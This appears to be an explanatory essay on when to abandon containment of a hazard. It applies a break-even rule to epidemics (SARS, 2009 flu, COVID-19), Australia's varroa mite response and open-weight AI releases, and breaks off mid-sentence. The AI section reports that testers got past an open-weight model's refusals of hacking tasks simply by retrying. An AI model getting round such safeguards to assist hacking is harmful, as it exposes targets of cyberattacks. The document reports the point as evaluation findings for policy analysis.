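# Deciding when a dangerous AI capability can no longer be contained

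## What it means to judge that a hazard can no longer be contained

Containment is the effort to keep a hazard within a limited set of places or holders. Health authorities attempt it with new infections, agriculture departments with foreign pests, and governments with weapons and sensitive technologies. It sometimes works, but when it is going badly, someone has to judge whether to keep trying or to accept the spread and focus on limiting the harm. That person usually has a limited budget and only a rough idea of how far the hazard has spread.

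AI developers and governments now face a version of this decision. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced a two-week delay in making its model GLM-5.3 available for public download, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the rival developer Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the models defenders had been given a head start to prepare for "have now arrived". Pest control and public health have dealt with such decisions for far longer, and most of the useful distinctions come from those fields.

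### Four aims

Eradication means removing a hazard completely from an area, so that control work there can stop. In *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, a guide to managing invasions of pests and diseases, Hester and Bland (2024) include every individual and every viable seed in this requirement. Public health has a stricter definition. *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on ending infectious diseases, defines eradication as worldwide and permanent, and calls clearing a single area "elimination". Decision makers like eradication because the spending has an end date, whereas containment requires work at the boundary indefinitely.

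Delay means slowing the spread while conceding that it will continue. Researchers on invasive species disagree about whether this is a separate aim from containment. Hester and Bland treat it as "partial" containment, whereas Carrasco, Macleod and colleagues list it separately because the invaded area keeps growing. The UK government's *Coronavirus action plan* (2020) also separated the two. Its Contain phase was meant to stop the disease taking hold "for as long as is reasonably possible", and its Delay phase to lower the peak and push it away from winter. The distinction seems useful because the two aims have different tests of success. If a hazard crosses a boundary after six months, containment has failed, but an authority pursuing delay may have achieved its aim.

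Mitigation means accepting that a hazard will spread and reducing the harm it does. Hester and Bland give the example of the Seychelles black parrot, which rats were helping to push towards extinction. Extensive rat control did not relieve the pressure on the parrots, so conservationists tried rat-proof nesting boxes, and breeding improved even though the rats remained. Hester and Bland also describe an intermediate category, impact reduction, in which managers suppress a pest's numbers, often by releasing one of its natural enemies. Impact reduction is closer to mitigation than to containment because it does not limit the pest's range.

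An authority can pursue several of these aims at once. In early March 2020 the UK was already planning for delay and mitigation while it traced individual cases, and the tracing also helped to delay the epidemic. A biosecurity agency can hold a barrier at the edge of an infestation and eradicate small isolated populations behind it. Giving up is therefore often gradual. When the emerald ash borer, a tree-killing beetle, spread through North America, managers moved from eradication to containment, then to controlling outlying populations beyond the containment zone, and finally to biological control. Hester and Bland complain that many such programmes change aim by default, when the pest proves too difficult, without anyone assessing whether the next aim is feasible.

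### Three claims that sound alike

A person who says that a hazard "can't be contained any more" may mean that it has already spread, that nothing could now stop it spreading, or that the drawbacks of stopping it would outweigh the benefits. Each claim needs different evidence, and people can easily prove one and then act as if they had proved another.

Surveys are used to find out whether the hazard has spread. Biosecurity agencies call this delimitation, and it is hard early on because there may be only a few sightings, the route of entry may be unknown, and the first detection may be far from the centre of the outbreak. Even an accurate survey showing that a hazard has spread widely does not show that the spread is unstoppable. Australia eradicated equine influenza in 2007, after an outbreak, using movement restrictions, vaccination and quarantine.

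How far a hazard has spread is still relevant evidence. Hester and Bland cite a review of 136 eradication programmes that compared the size of the infested area, the speed of the reaction, prior knowledge and preparedness, and whether the campaign was on an island. Only the size of the area had a statistically significant relation to success. Wide spread therefore lowers the odds of eradication, probably by a lot, but not to zero.

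Whether anything could stop the hazard depends on what is technically feasible, which can change. A new vaccine, a better sensor or a newly available biological control agent may make a strategy that managers had dropped workable again. A judgment that a hazard cannot be stopped therefore applies only to the tools available when it is made.

Eradication may be technically possible and still a poor use of money compared with the alternatives. In *Value of information analysis as a decision support tool for biosecurity*, Runge (2017) says that eradication is usually more cost-effective for small infestations, and containment is more cost-effective beyond a certain size. In that case, deciding that eradication is no longer worth the money is a reason to contain the infestation, not to move straight to mitigation. Hester and Bland add a political condition. A technically and economically sound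 programme can collapse because urban residents refuse aerial spraying or because the public likes the animal in question (their examples include grey squirrels in Italy).

### Two errors and a break-even rule

An authority that gives up on containment too early suffers losses that containment would have prevented, and it often cannot reverse the decision because the hazard soon grows too large to contain. One that gives up too late wastes money on an effort that cannot succeed and loses time it could have spent preparing. Failed programmes can also reduce the public trust an agency will need for the next outbreak. Hester and Bland attribute some late decisions to the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon a course because one has already spent so much on it.

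AI policymakers face a similar problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Their uncertainty is mostly about how dangerous the technology is, whereas an authority deciding about containment may know the danger well but be unsure whether its efforts will succeed.

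Since the two errors rarely cost the same, being "more likely than not" to succeed is the wrong test. A simple rule does better. Let p be the chance that containment succeeds, L the loss it would avert, C what it will cost from now on, and D the extra harm from preparing late if it fails. The comparison is with stopping today and turning to mitigation at once. Continue while

p × L > C + (1 − p) × D

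Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even point:

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

Suppose L is 1,000, C is 50 and D is 100, all in the same unit. The break-even p is 150 / 1,100, or about 14%. At a 20% chance of success, the authority expects to avert losses of 200, against a cost of 50 and an expected late-preparation harm of 80. Continuing therefore has an expected net gain of 70, even though it will fail four times out of five. At a 10% chance, the expected benefit is 100 and the expected cost and harm total 140, so the authority should stop. Containment can be worth pursuing even when it will probably fail, and a failure does not by itself show that trying was a mistake.

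Doctors have used the same arithmetic for decades. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor who cannot run any more tests should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the containment case, B is what the authority gains by continuing when containment would work (L − C, or 950), and H is what it loses by continuing when containment would not work (C + D, or 150). Giving up too early therefore loses a bit over six times as much as giving up too late, and the formula gives the same 14% threshold.

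A real calculation of this kind can produce a much lower figure. Jetter, Hamilton and Klotz (2002), in *Eradication costs calculated... Red imported fire ants threaten agriculture, wildlife and homes*, analysed a $65.4 million programme to eradicate red imported fire ants from California. They estimated that the ants, once established, would cost the state between $387 million and $989 million a year. The programme was worth its cost if its chance of success was at least 1.67% on the low damage estimate, or 0.65% on the high one. Their calculation has no D, so the break-even point is the cost of the programme divided by the total loss over all years.

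We should probably be a little suspicious of such a low bar. When L is huge, nearly any programme passes, and the decision depends on whether the true chance of success is 1% or 3%, which nobody can estimate very confidently. People running programmes also tend to err towards optimism. Hester and Bland list over-optimism about success, underestimated costs and a poor grasp of the infestation's initial extent among the reasons that eradications fail. Jetter and colleagues compared total eradication only with letting the ants establish themselves. They left out containment and slowing the spread, either of which might have been better than both.

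The rule still has practical consequences. C covers only future spending, so the calculation excludes money already spent. The authority has to redo the calculation as p changes, ideally under conditions for review that it wrote down at the start. It can also estimate what better information is worth. In the example with a 20% chance, an authority that knew in advance whether containment would work would continue only in the one case out of five where it does, and would come out 190 ahead on average instead of 70. Perfect foresight is therefore worth up to 120, more than double the cost of containment. Runge does this type of calculation for fire ants in Queensland, to find the maximum value of learning the true extent of the infestation before choosing a strategy.

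The same reasoning applies to the opposite decision, that a hazard has been eliminated. In *Optimal eradication*, McCarthy, Baxter and colleagues ask how many years an agency should keep looking for an invasive plant after surveys stop finding it. Agencies often stop at an arbitrary level of confidence that the plant is gone. McCarthy and colleagues propose weighing the cost of further surveys against the damage if the plant is still there, and stopping when looking costs more than it is expected to save.

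### When containment only buys time

An effort that eventually fails can still be valuable if it first holds a hazard back for months, a benefit the calculation so far leaves out. Under the UK's coronavirus plan, delay was meant to give researchers time to test drugs and begin developing vaccines, and to move the peak away from the season when hospitals are busy with flu.

To include this, replace the harm D with a gain G, the harm that people avert by using the extra time. The authority should continue while p × L + (1 − p) × G exceeds C. If G is 30 in the earlier example, the break-even chance drops from 14% to about 2%. If G is more than 50, it exceeds C, so containment is worth continuing even with no chance of lasting success.

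The value of the delay then depends on whether somebody uses the time. An authority that contains the hazard for half a year but prepares nothing gains nothing and still incurs D. One that prepares during containment can reduce D, even if the delay brings no other benefit. If D falls to zero, the break-even chance is 5%, or still only 7% if the preparations add 20 to the cost. Defenders presumably deal with the worst weaknesses first, so each further month of delay saves less, while containing an invasion front takes more effort as the invasion grows. The time to stop is when the next month would cost more than it saves, even if the campaign as a whole has saved far more than it cost.

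### Model weights, and why a release is final

A dangerous AI capability usually spreads as a file. An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Most current models learn to do this from data, and what they learn is stored in their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues report, but anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable computers can run the model without training it again.

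The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders use the model through the developer's service. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and modify them. This lets researchers study the model, hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people without much money adapt it to, say, a minority language. It also removes most of the developer's controls. The model's training to refuse harmful requests remains after release, but users with the weights can often reverse it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not need to reverse this training in one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers got past the model's occasional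 refusals of hacking tasks by trying again a few times.

Nobody can undo such a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but copies remain on private machines and their owners can post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version and has no way to make people install it. In the vocabulary above, eradication is no longer an available aim for that model. Containment is available only for weights that are not yet out, and there it includes guarding against theft as well as deciding against release. (As of December 2025 there were no confirmed public cases of stolen model weights.)

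*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) distinguishes measures that limit who has a capability from measures that reduce the harm once someone misuses it, which is close to the line between containment and mitigation. It argues that limits on capabilities are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. The last condition is largely about C, because a blunt restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse, and the cost of containing an AI capability includes the legitimate work that the restriction prevents.

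Even a temporary restriction can be useful because it delays the spread of a capability. AISI found that leading open-weight models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and it describes that gap as time for defenders to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

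## Epidemics: from tracing every case to treating the sick

The break-even rule requires an estimate of p, the chance that containment succeeds. In many fields that estimate is little better than a guess, but epidemiologists can often use a disease's first few hundred cases to measure the traits that determine whether it can be contained. Public health also has several well-documented examples of authorities giving up on containment, and official reviews have examined some of them.

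### When isolation is enough

A new infectious disease usually arrives before there is a vaccine or a good treatment. Health authorities can still isolate people who have symptoms, then trace and quarantine those they may have infected. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) worked out when these measures are enough to control an outbreak, which depends mostly on two quantities. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. θ (theta) is the share of these infections caused by people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

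Isolating the sick prevents only the transmission that would have happened after symptoms appeared. If every patient went into perfect isolation at the first symptom, each would still have infected R0 × θ other people. The outbreak dies out if that number is below 1:

R0 × θ < 1, or equivalently θ < 1/R0

With an R0 of 4, for example, perfect isolation of people with symptoms can contain an outbreak only if the share of transmission before symptoms, θ, is less than a quarter. Real isolation is never perfect. If it removes only a share ε of the transmission after symptoms, each case infects an average of R0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others, and this number has to be below 1.

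SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a lung infection that spread internationally in 2003, passes easily between people. Fraser and colleagues put its R0 at 2 to 4 and its θ at less than 11%, so under perfect isolation each case would infect at most 0.44 others. Another team's estimates of R0 ran as high as 7, but even then each case would infect at most 0.77 others. Isolation also doesn't have to be perfect. It has to remove about 84% of the transmission after symptoms at an R0 of 4, and only 56% at an R0 of 2.

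Fraser and colleagues estimated that 30% to 50% of pandemic influenza transmission (θ) happens before symptoms. Perfect isolation of people with symptoms would then stop a strain only if its R0 were below 2 when θ is 50%, or below 3.3 when θ is 30%. They also estimated θ for smallpox and HIV. The last column of the table shows 1/θ, the R0 below which perfect isolation would stop each disease.

| Infection | R0 | θ | Highest R0 that perfect isolation alone can control |
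|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | under 11% | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | at least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21, no lower bound | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | 1.25 at most |

HIV is much less transmissible than smallpox, but isolation and tracing would have done little against its early spread, because people pass it on for years before they fall ill.

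Contact tracing prevents some of the transmission that isolation misses. When a patient falls ill, tracers look for the people the patient has already infected and quarantine them, ideally before they become infectious. At the top of the estimated ranges for smallpox, each case would still infect 2.8 others even with 90% effective isolation. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, adding tracing brought even this under control. They found that tracing could cut transmission up to a further fourfold when isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing adds little when θ is very low, since isolation is then enough, or when θ is very high, since tracers have to start from somebody with symptoms.

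Tracers also have to work faster than the disease spreads. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases doubles in roughly 0.7 × Tg / (R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the next. For influenza, Tg is about three days, so an R0 of 2 means cases double about every two days. Someone who feels ill at work may not go home until the evening, which is a substantial delay for influenza. Any such delay has the same effect as a higher θ, because it adds to the transmission before isolation.

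These best-case calculations assume that people mix at random and that tracers find every contact at once. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, describes R0 and θ as a useful rule of thumb but says that many other factors have to be considered, including how distinctive the symptoms are and how much infectiousness varies between people. A test that finds infected people without symptoms lets an authority isolate them as well, so a disease that fails the condition may still be controllable if the authority has enough tests.

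### SARS in 2003

Health authorities contained SARS without a vaccine or a proven drug, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. By July 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare that the known chains of transmission had ended. The disease had killed about 800 people, and a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts the economic cost at around $40 billion.

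The timing of the illness made SARS much easier to contain. The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, and detailed studies of clusters had found no confirmed transmission from anyone without symptoms. Hospitals therefore had several days to isolate a patient before the most infectious period. They needed this time because even late in the Hong Kong outbreak, after public announcements had shortened the delay, patients were still waiting two days or more before going into hospital. With influenza, a delay that long would have covered most of the infectious period.

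Fraser and colleagues credit both the response and the properties of the virus for the containment of SARS, which seems right. SARS therefore doesn't prove that tracing works in general, because the same effort could well have failed against a disease with a θ of 50%. Some outbreaks also end without much help. The same witness recalls that bird flu in Vietnam the following year killed roughly 60% of those infected but never got beyond about 100 cases, and calls this luck. Thompson and colleagues also distinguish outbreaks that fade out by chance from those that people bring under control. An agency that mistakes the first kind for the second will overestimate p next time.

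### Influenza in 2009

Before 2009 the WHO had a protocol for stopping an influenza pandemic at its source. Officials would draw a zone around the first cluster of cases, restrict movement and give antiviral drugs to the healthy people inside it as well as the sick. This partly avoided the problem of θ, since nobody needed to know who in the zone was infected. Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues had simulated a policy of this kind in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (2005). They found that it could work if R0 was below 1.8, 3 million courses of the drugs were stockpiled, and health workers found cases and handed out the drugs quickly.

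The new H1N1 strain that appeared in 2009, often called swine flu, was only mildly transmissible, with early estimates putting its R0 at about 1.4 to 1.6. But by the time laboratories identified it in late April, it had been spreading in Mexico for weeks, and there were confirmed cases in the United States, Canada and Spain. Health officials could no longer draw a containment zone around a single cluster. On 27 April the WHO said that containment was not feasible and that countries should focus on mitigation. It based this on how widely the virus had already spread, without waiting to learn how severe the disease would be.

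The UK continued its own containment effort for about two more months. Health workers tested suspected cases, traced their contacts and gave the contacts antivirals, and some schools closed. On 2 July the Health Secretary, Andy Burnham, announced a move to a "treatment" phase. Doctors would diagnose from symptoms without waiting for laboratory results, tracing would stop, and antivirals would go to people who were ill. Burnham told Parliament that cases were doubling every week and could pass 100,000 a day by the end of August. Most patients so far had recovered without serious illness.

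The 2009 virus passes the R0 × θ test, since even with θ at 50% and R0 at 1.6, the product is 0.8. But isolation was hard to carry out. On those figures, it would have had to prevent three quarters of the transmission after symptoms appeared, starting immediately, for an illness that many people took for an ordinary cold or flu. Failing the test can show that isolation cannot work, but a disease that passes may still be uncontainable for practical reasons.

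The UK seems to have switched because tracing was taking up staff whom the health service would soon need for patients, and because most cases were mild, so containment could prevent less harm. The summer wave in England peaked at around 110,000 cases a week, far below the forecast of 100,000 a day. That error probably did not change the decision, since tracers could not have kept up with the lower number either. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the UK's governments in 2010, judged it proportionate and effective overall. She was also judging vaccines, communications and much else, so her verdict is only weak evidence that the switch came at the right time.

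### COVID-19 in the UK

In early 2020 researchers had rough estimates of R0 for COVID-19 but did not know θ, so Hellewell and colleagues (2020) simulated a range of possibilities in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*. According to the review *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention through contact tracing*, each simulated outbreak began with 5, 20 or 40 introduced cases. The modellers varied R0, the delay before isolation, the share of contacts traced and the share of transmission before symptoms. They counted an outbreak as controlled if it ended within about three months without growing too large. At an R0 of 1.5, tracing fewer than half of all contacts was enough in most scenarios. At an R0 of 2.5 it took more than 70%, and at 3.5 more than 90%.

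In Hellewell and colleagues' model, the chance of containing COVID-19 depended on how many infections a country already had when it began tracing and isolating cases, and few countries knew that number. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a summary of early COVID-19 models, reports their finding that at higher values of R0, tracing and isolation worked only when less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. That finding was for outbreaks that began with 40 cases. Smaller outbreaks were easier to stop, so it does not show that containment was hopeless.

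Other modelling gave better results for tracing but showed that it would take a lot of work. Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, used a survey of the social encounters of more than 5,800 people. They predicted that with effective tracing fewer than one case in six would infect anyone whom the tracers missed, but that tracers would have to follow up an average of 36 people per case. At a hundred new cases a day, that would be 3,600 people every day. Adding staff helps only briefly while cases grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an agency that doubles its number of tracers gains three days.

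On 12 March 2020 the UK moved from the "contain" phase of its action plan to "delay", and stopped testing and tracing in the community. *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020), a commentary published the next day, described it as still unclear whether isolation and tracing could contain a new outbreak. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, attributes the decision to a more immediate problem, a lack of tests, equipment and capacity to process samples. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* covers the inquiry's report on testing and tracing, published in November 2026. Hallett describes the early attempt at containment as "doomed to fail", because the system could handle only a relatively small number of cases.

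Running out of tracers or tests is a different trigger from finding untraceable cases, although the two often happen together. New patients with no known link to earlier ones are evidence of chains of infection that nobody is following. A shortage of tracers or tests shows that this agency cannot contain the disease now, but a better-prepared one might have been able to. The UK had a working test by mid-January, and according to the Inquiry, Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had markedly lower death rates over the first six months. The systematic review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* reports that Hong Kong had only 1,084 cases and four deaths in its first four and a half months.

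That review rates the observational evidence for tracing as very low in certainty, because the places that traced well usually did other things well too. The modelling evidence is firmer but assumes prompt and thorough work. In one model, tracing cut the number of people each case infected from 2.2 to 0.57. The review concludes that to get similar results, health workers need to isolate a patient and quarantine at least 80% of the patient's contacts within two to three days of the first symptoms. The UK was far from achieving this in March 2020.

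### Did the UK give up too late or too early?

The Inquiry criticises the UK both for holding on to containment too long and for having so little testing and tracing that it had to stop, which can look contradictory. According to BBC News, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that scientific advisers had not recommended a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. It also found that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread in the UK.

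The findings are compatible because the UK was slow to give up on tracing as its main defence, and then slow to adopt something stronger. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates, and that only slowing the spread risked overwhelming the health service. The government advised people to keep their distance and isolate on 16 March, and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In the Inquiry's view, the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and introducing tougher restrictions sooner might have made it shorter or even unnecessary.

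A lockdown reduces everybody's contacts, so it can work without anyone knowing who is infected, and its success hardly depends on θ. The epidemic could therefore still be controlled after tracing failed, but at far greater expense. The UK's plan, which moved from containing to delaying to mitigating, probably made this harder to see because it suggested that every failure should be followed by a more modest aim. There are also intermediate aims, and Thompson and colleagues give the example of mpox in 2022 and 2023, when the UK thought it impossible to eliminate the disease locally in the time available and tried instead to keep each case infecting fewer than one other person on average.

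The Inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction in first-wave deaths. BBC News points out that the Inquiry does not suggest the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic would have been lower, because that depended on much that happened later. Some of those 23,000 people might have caught the virus the following winter. But anyone who avoided infection until a vaccine was available was much better off, so postponing infections helped a lot even where it did not prevent them.

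Border controls might have postponed more of them. Hallett thinks that suspending flights from China in February 2020 could have given hospitals valuable extra time. In one early model, which *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* also summarises, screening travellers and alerting them to symptoms could delay a local outbreak by 83 days or more if fewer than one infected traveller arrived a week. About 6.8 million people arrived in the UK by air in February, many from places other than China, so the UK would probably have passed that rate early and the delay would have been shorter.

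Ministers did later build a large tracing system, which the Inquiry describes as extremely effective once established. By then there were far more infections, and the disruption from tracing grew with them. Quarantining contacts inconveniences a few hundred people when a disease is rare, but it keeps a noticeable part of the workforce at home when the disease is common. In one week of the pandemic, about 4.5 million people, 7% of UK adults, were isolating, which had a direct effect on the economy, according to the LBC account.

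### New Zealand and the wait for a vaccine

New Zealand's switch in March 2020 went in the opposite direction. Its pandemic planning was based largely on influenza, which countries usually expect to slow and cope with. As cases rose, it closed its border to most travellers, went into a strict lockdown and aimed for elimination, meaning no transmission within the country. It achieved this by June. For most of the next fourteen months, people lived fairly normally behind the closed border, with short lockdowns when the virus got in. Thompson and colleagues note that Australia, South Korea and China also pursued elimination.

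Elimination has no obvious end date while the rest of the world is still infected, because each arrival in New Zealand could bring the virus back. But the policy could postpone the epidemic until people had some protection. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020. New Zealand started somewhat later, when most of its people were still uninfected.

The Delta variant, which spreads more easily than the original virus, reached Auckland in August 2021. Seven weeks of lockdown did not bring cases back to zero. On 4 October the Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a gradual move away from elimination. She said elimination had mattered because there had been no vaccine, but now there was one. By then New Zealand had recorded fewer than 30 deaths from COVID-19.

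It is hard to say which of these changes was decisive. Delta had lowered the chance of getting back to zero cases, and the lockdown was doing more harm the longer it lasted. Vaccination had reduced the loss from giving up, which greatly raises the chance of success needed to justify continuing. In the earlier example, an authority fully prepared for failure should continue if the chance of success is above 5%. If a vaccine cuts the loss to a tenth, the chance has to be above 50%. A government could reasonably drop a policy in October 2021 that it had been right to adopt in March 2020, even if the policy had become no harder to carry out.

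Giving up containment was still dangerous after vaccines arrived. The UK eased restrictions during 2021. The Omicron variant was less severe than earlier variants but much more transmissible, and more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought that all four of the UK's governments had taken a risk in the second half of 2021, and that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

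New Zealand had also taken a gamble at the start, because in March 2020 nobody could be sure that a vaccine would arrive within a year, or at all. Without one, the country would eventually have had to choose between keeping its border closed indefinitely and letting the virus into a population with almost no immunity.

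## Pest invasions: Australia's decision to stop eradicating the varroa mite

Australian authorities follow a procedure they agreed in advance when deciding whether to keep fighting a new plant pest. The Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed is a legal agreement between the federal government, every state and territory, and the main crop industries. Its current version, Plant Health Australia's *Government and Plant Industry Cost Sharing Deed* (2026), sets out who decides, who pays and what happens if eradication fails. It also covers pests of bees, which pollinate many crops. The attempt to eradicate the varroa mite, a bee parasite, between June 2022 and September 2023 was the largest response under the deed up to that time.

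### Feasible, and worth the cost

Two committees share the decision. A consultative committee of technical experts from governments and industry assesses the outbreak and recommends a response. The National Management Group, whose members head the agriculture agencies and the affected industry bodies, then votes on the recommendation. Under Plant Health Australia's *PLANTPLAN Part 1* (2022), the manual for these responses, the experts can recommend eradication only if it is both technically feasible and cost beneficial. If they find it isn't technically feasible, they don't have to weigh the costs and benefits.

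The manual lists nine criteria for technical feasibility:

1. the pest's biology, including how readily it spreads and persists
2. the state of the outbreak, including its extent and whether quarantine can hold it
3. how reliably laboratories can identify the pest
4. whether surveyors can find every site where it may be present
5. whether a control method can remove the pest faster than it spreads
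6. the likelihood of repeated introductions
7. whether the public and the affected industries accept the measures
8. legal obstacles
9. whether staff, chemicals and other resources are available

An outbreak does not have to meet all nine. The committee marks each one as a help, an obstacle or an unknown, and decides how much weight to give it. The fifth resembles the epidemiologists' test of whether each case infects fewer than one other person.

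The break-even rule can justify a programme with even a small chance of success, but an Australian committee never makes the break-even comparison once it has declared eradication infeasible. The Australian test is probably easier to apply, but it could end a programme that was still worth continuing. The manual also does not say how low the chance of success must be for eradication to count as infeasible.

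Governments and industry share the cost of eradication according to how much of the benefit is public and how much is private, regardless of the odds of success. Each response plan must include a spending limit and measurable trigger points. When the outbreak reaches a trigger point, experts must reconsider whether eradication is feasible. If it is not, the National Management Group can end the response or begin a "transition to management", a programme that normally lasts up to 12 months and prepares people to live with the pest.

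### From Newcastle to Kempsey

*Varroa destructor* is a mite about the size of a sesame seed that feeds on honey bees. Infested colonies usually die within three years if beekeepers do not treat them. Before 2022, Australia was the only major honey-producing country without the mite, and no country had ever eradicated it.

On 22 June 2022 a laboratory identified varroa mites in hives that the authorities kept at the Port of Newcastle, in New South Wales, to give early warning of new pests. Three of the six hives contained a total of seven mites. The state stopped all movement of bees and hives for 72 hours (Mshelbwala, Mulholland and colleagues, 2025, *Spatial and environmental drivers of Varroa destructor detection in New South Wales*). It planned to destroy every European honey bee colony, managed or wild, in red eradication zones within 10 km of infested apiaries. Outside these it set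 up purple zones for surveillance and blue zones where beekeepers had to notify the authorities about their hives.

The mite seemed to stay within about 10,000 square kilometres around Newcastle for more than a year, according to the Newcastle Herald. On 27 June 2023 the National Management Group said eradication was still "both technically feasible and cost beneficial" and praised the progress so far. It raised the spending limit from $55.3 million to $132 million (all sums in this case are in Australian dollars).

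Twelve weeks later, on 19 September, the National Management Group declared eradication no longer feasible "based on technical grounds", in the words of the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Varroa destructor* (2023). In August inspectors had found mites in the Riverina and Sunraysia, inland regions where beekeepers take their hives to pollinate almonds, and a large infestation around Kempsey, on the north coast. The New Daily's *Beekeepers ponder future as deadly mite takes hold* (2023) reports that varroa had been around Kempsey since March and that the failure to detect it was the tipping point. The group had still confirmed on 1 September that eradication would continue, and a week later it had agreed to adjust the size of new zones to the risk.

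Chris Anderson, New South Wales's deputy chief plant protection officer, reviewed the failure in a webinar, the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *What can we learn from the response to Varroa destructor in Australia?* (2025). The land under eradication measures grew from 2% of the state in the early phases to 3% and then 6% by September 2023. The share of registered beekeepers directly affected by the response rose from about one in six in January 2023 to one in three by September. Compliance fell as support fell. At Kempsey, many beekeepers had not carried out measures that would have revealed the mites sooner, so the loss of public acceptance (the seventh criterion) also made infested sites harder to find (the fourth). Anderson would like committees to judge social feasibility separately and give it the same standing as technical feasibility and cost.

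The *National Varroa Mite (Varroa destructor) Response Plan* (2024) counts 47,060 hives destroyed by 10 January 2024. This probably includes some hives whose owners chose to have them destroyed after the decision to stop eradication. The cost was more than $100 million.

Beekeepers were divided over the unanimous vote on 19 September. The Australian Honey Bee Industry Council (AHBIC, 2023) consulted its ten member bodies, which all supported eradication in June, were split in August, and favoured transition by a majority in September. Trevor Thompson, a beekeeper in Wagga Wagga, told Region Riverina (2023) that the decision was wrong. Daniel Costa, a beekeeper on the north coast, complained instead about the eradication effort. Officials had destroyed 500 of his 750 hives in early September, and he told The New Daily that he believed it was "all in vain".

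### Infestations that nobody has found

The confirmed extent of an infestation is a lower bound, because surveys miss sites but rarely invent them. If surveyors check a share c of all sites, and their test finds the pest in a share s of the infested sites they check, they should expect to find

found = true number × c × s

Suppose inspectors check 40% of all apiaries with a test that detects 70% of infestations, and they find 100 infested apiaries. The best estimate of the true number is 100 / (0.4 × 0.7), or about 357. This assumes that infested apiaries are as common in the unchecked 60% as in the checked 40%.

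Varroa may not be obvious in a hive for 12 to 24 months, so there can be more infestations than anyone has noticed. If infestations doubled every six months and took a year to become noticeable, the total would be four times the number anyone could notice. The discovery at Newcastle was late, since mites had probably drifted into the port from more heavily infested colonies to the north.

Beekeepers had also been checking their hives. In early 2022 they submitted more than 1,000 results from "sugar shakes", which use sugar to dislodge mites from bees, and results from all along the coast were negative. The method may have missed some mites. Mshelbwala and colleagues analysed inspections of 10,118 apiaries, 984 of them positive, and found that the odds of detecting mites were nearly eight times higher with an alcohol wash than with a sugar shake. The odds were also about four times higher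 when members of the public did the testing instead of officials, but this is harder to interpret because beekeepers may be more likely to test hives they already suspect are infested.

The number of known infested properties rose to around 100 by the end of August 2022, then barely moved until about January. Anderson now calls this "a bit of an illusion around delimitation". The response had too few people to survey, destroy hives, poison wild colonies and dispose of the remains everywhere at once, and surveillance had slowed. Managers took the flat count as a sign that the emergency was easing, although it would have been reassuring only if people were still searching as hard as before. They replaced the emergency team with an ordinary programme that had less access to extra staff. When surveyors improved their methods from January, detections climbed again.

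Even an accurate boundary would not have been enough to contain the mite. Anderson says that people easily confuse drawing a ring around an infestation with stopping the pest at that ring.

### How the odds fall with area

The best-known figures on the size of an infestation come from weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) examined attempts to eradicate them in California, and EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises the results:

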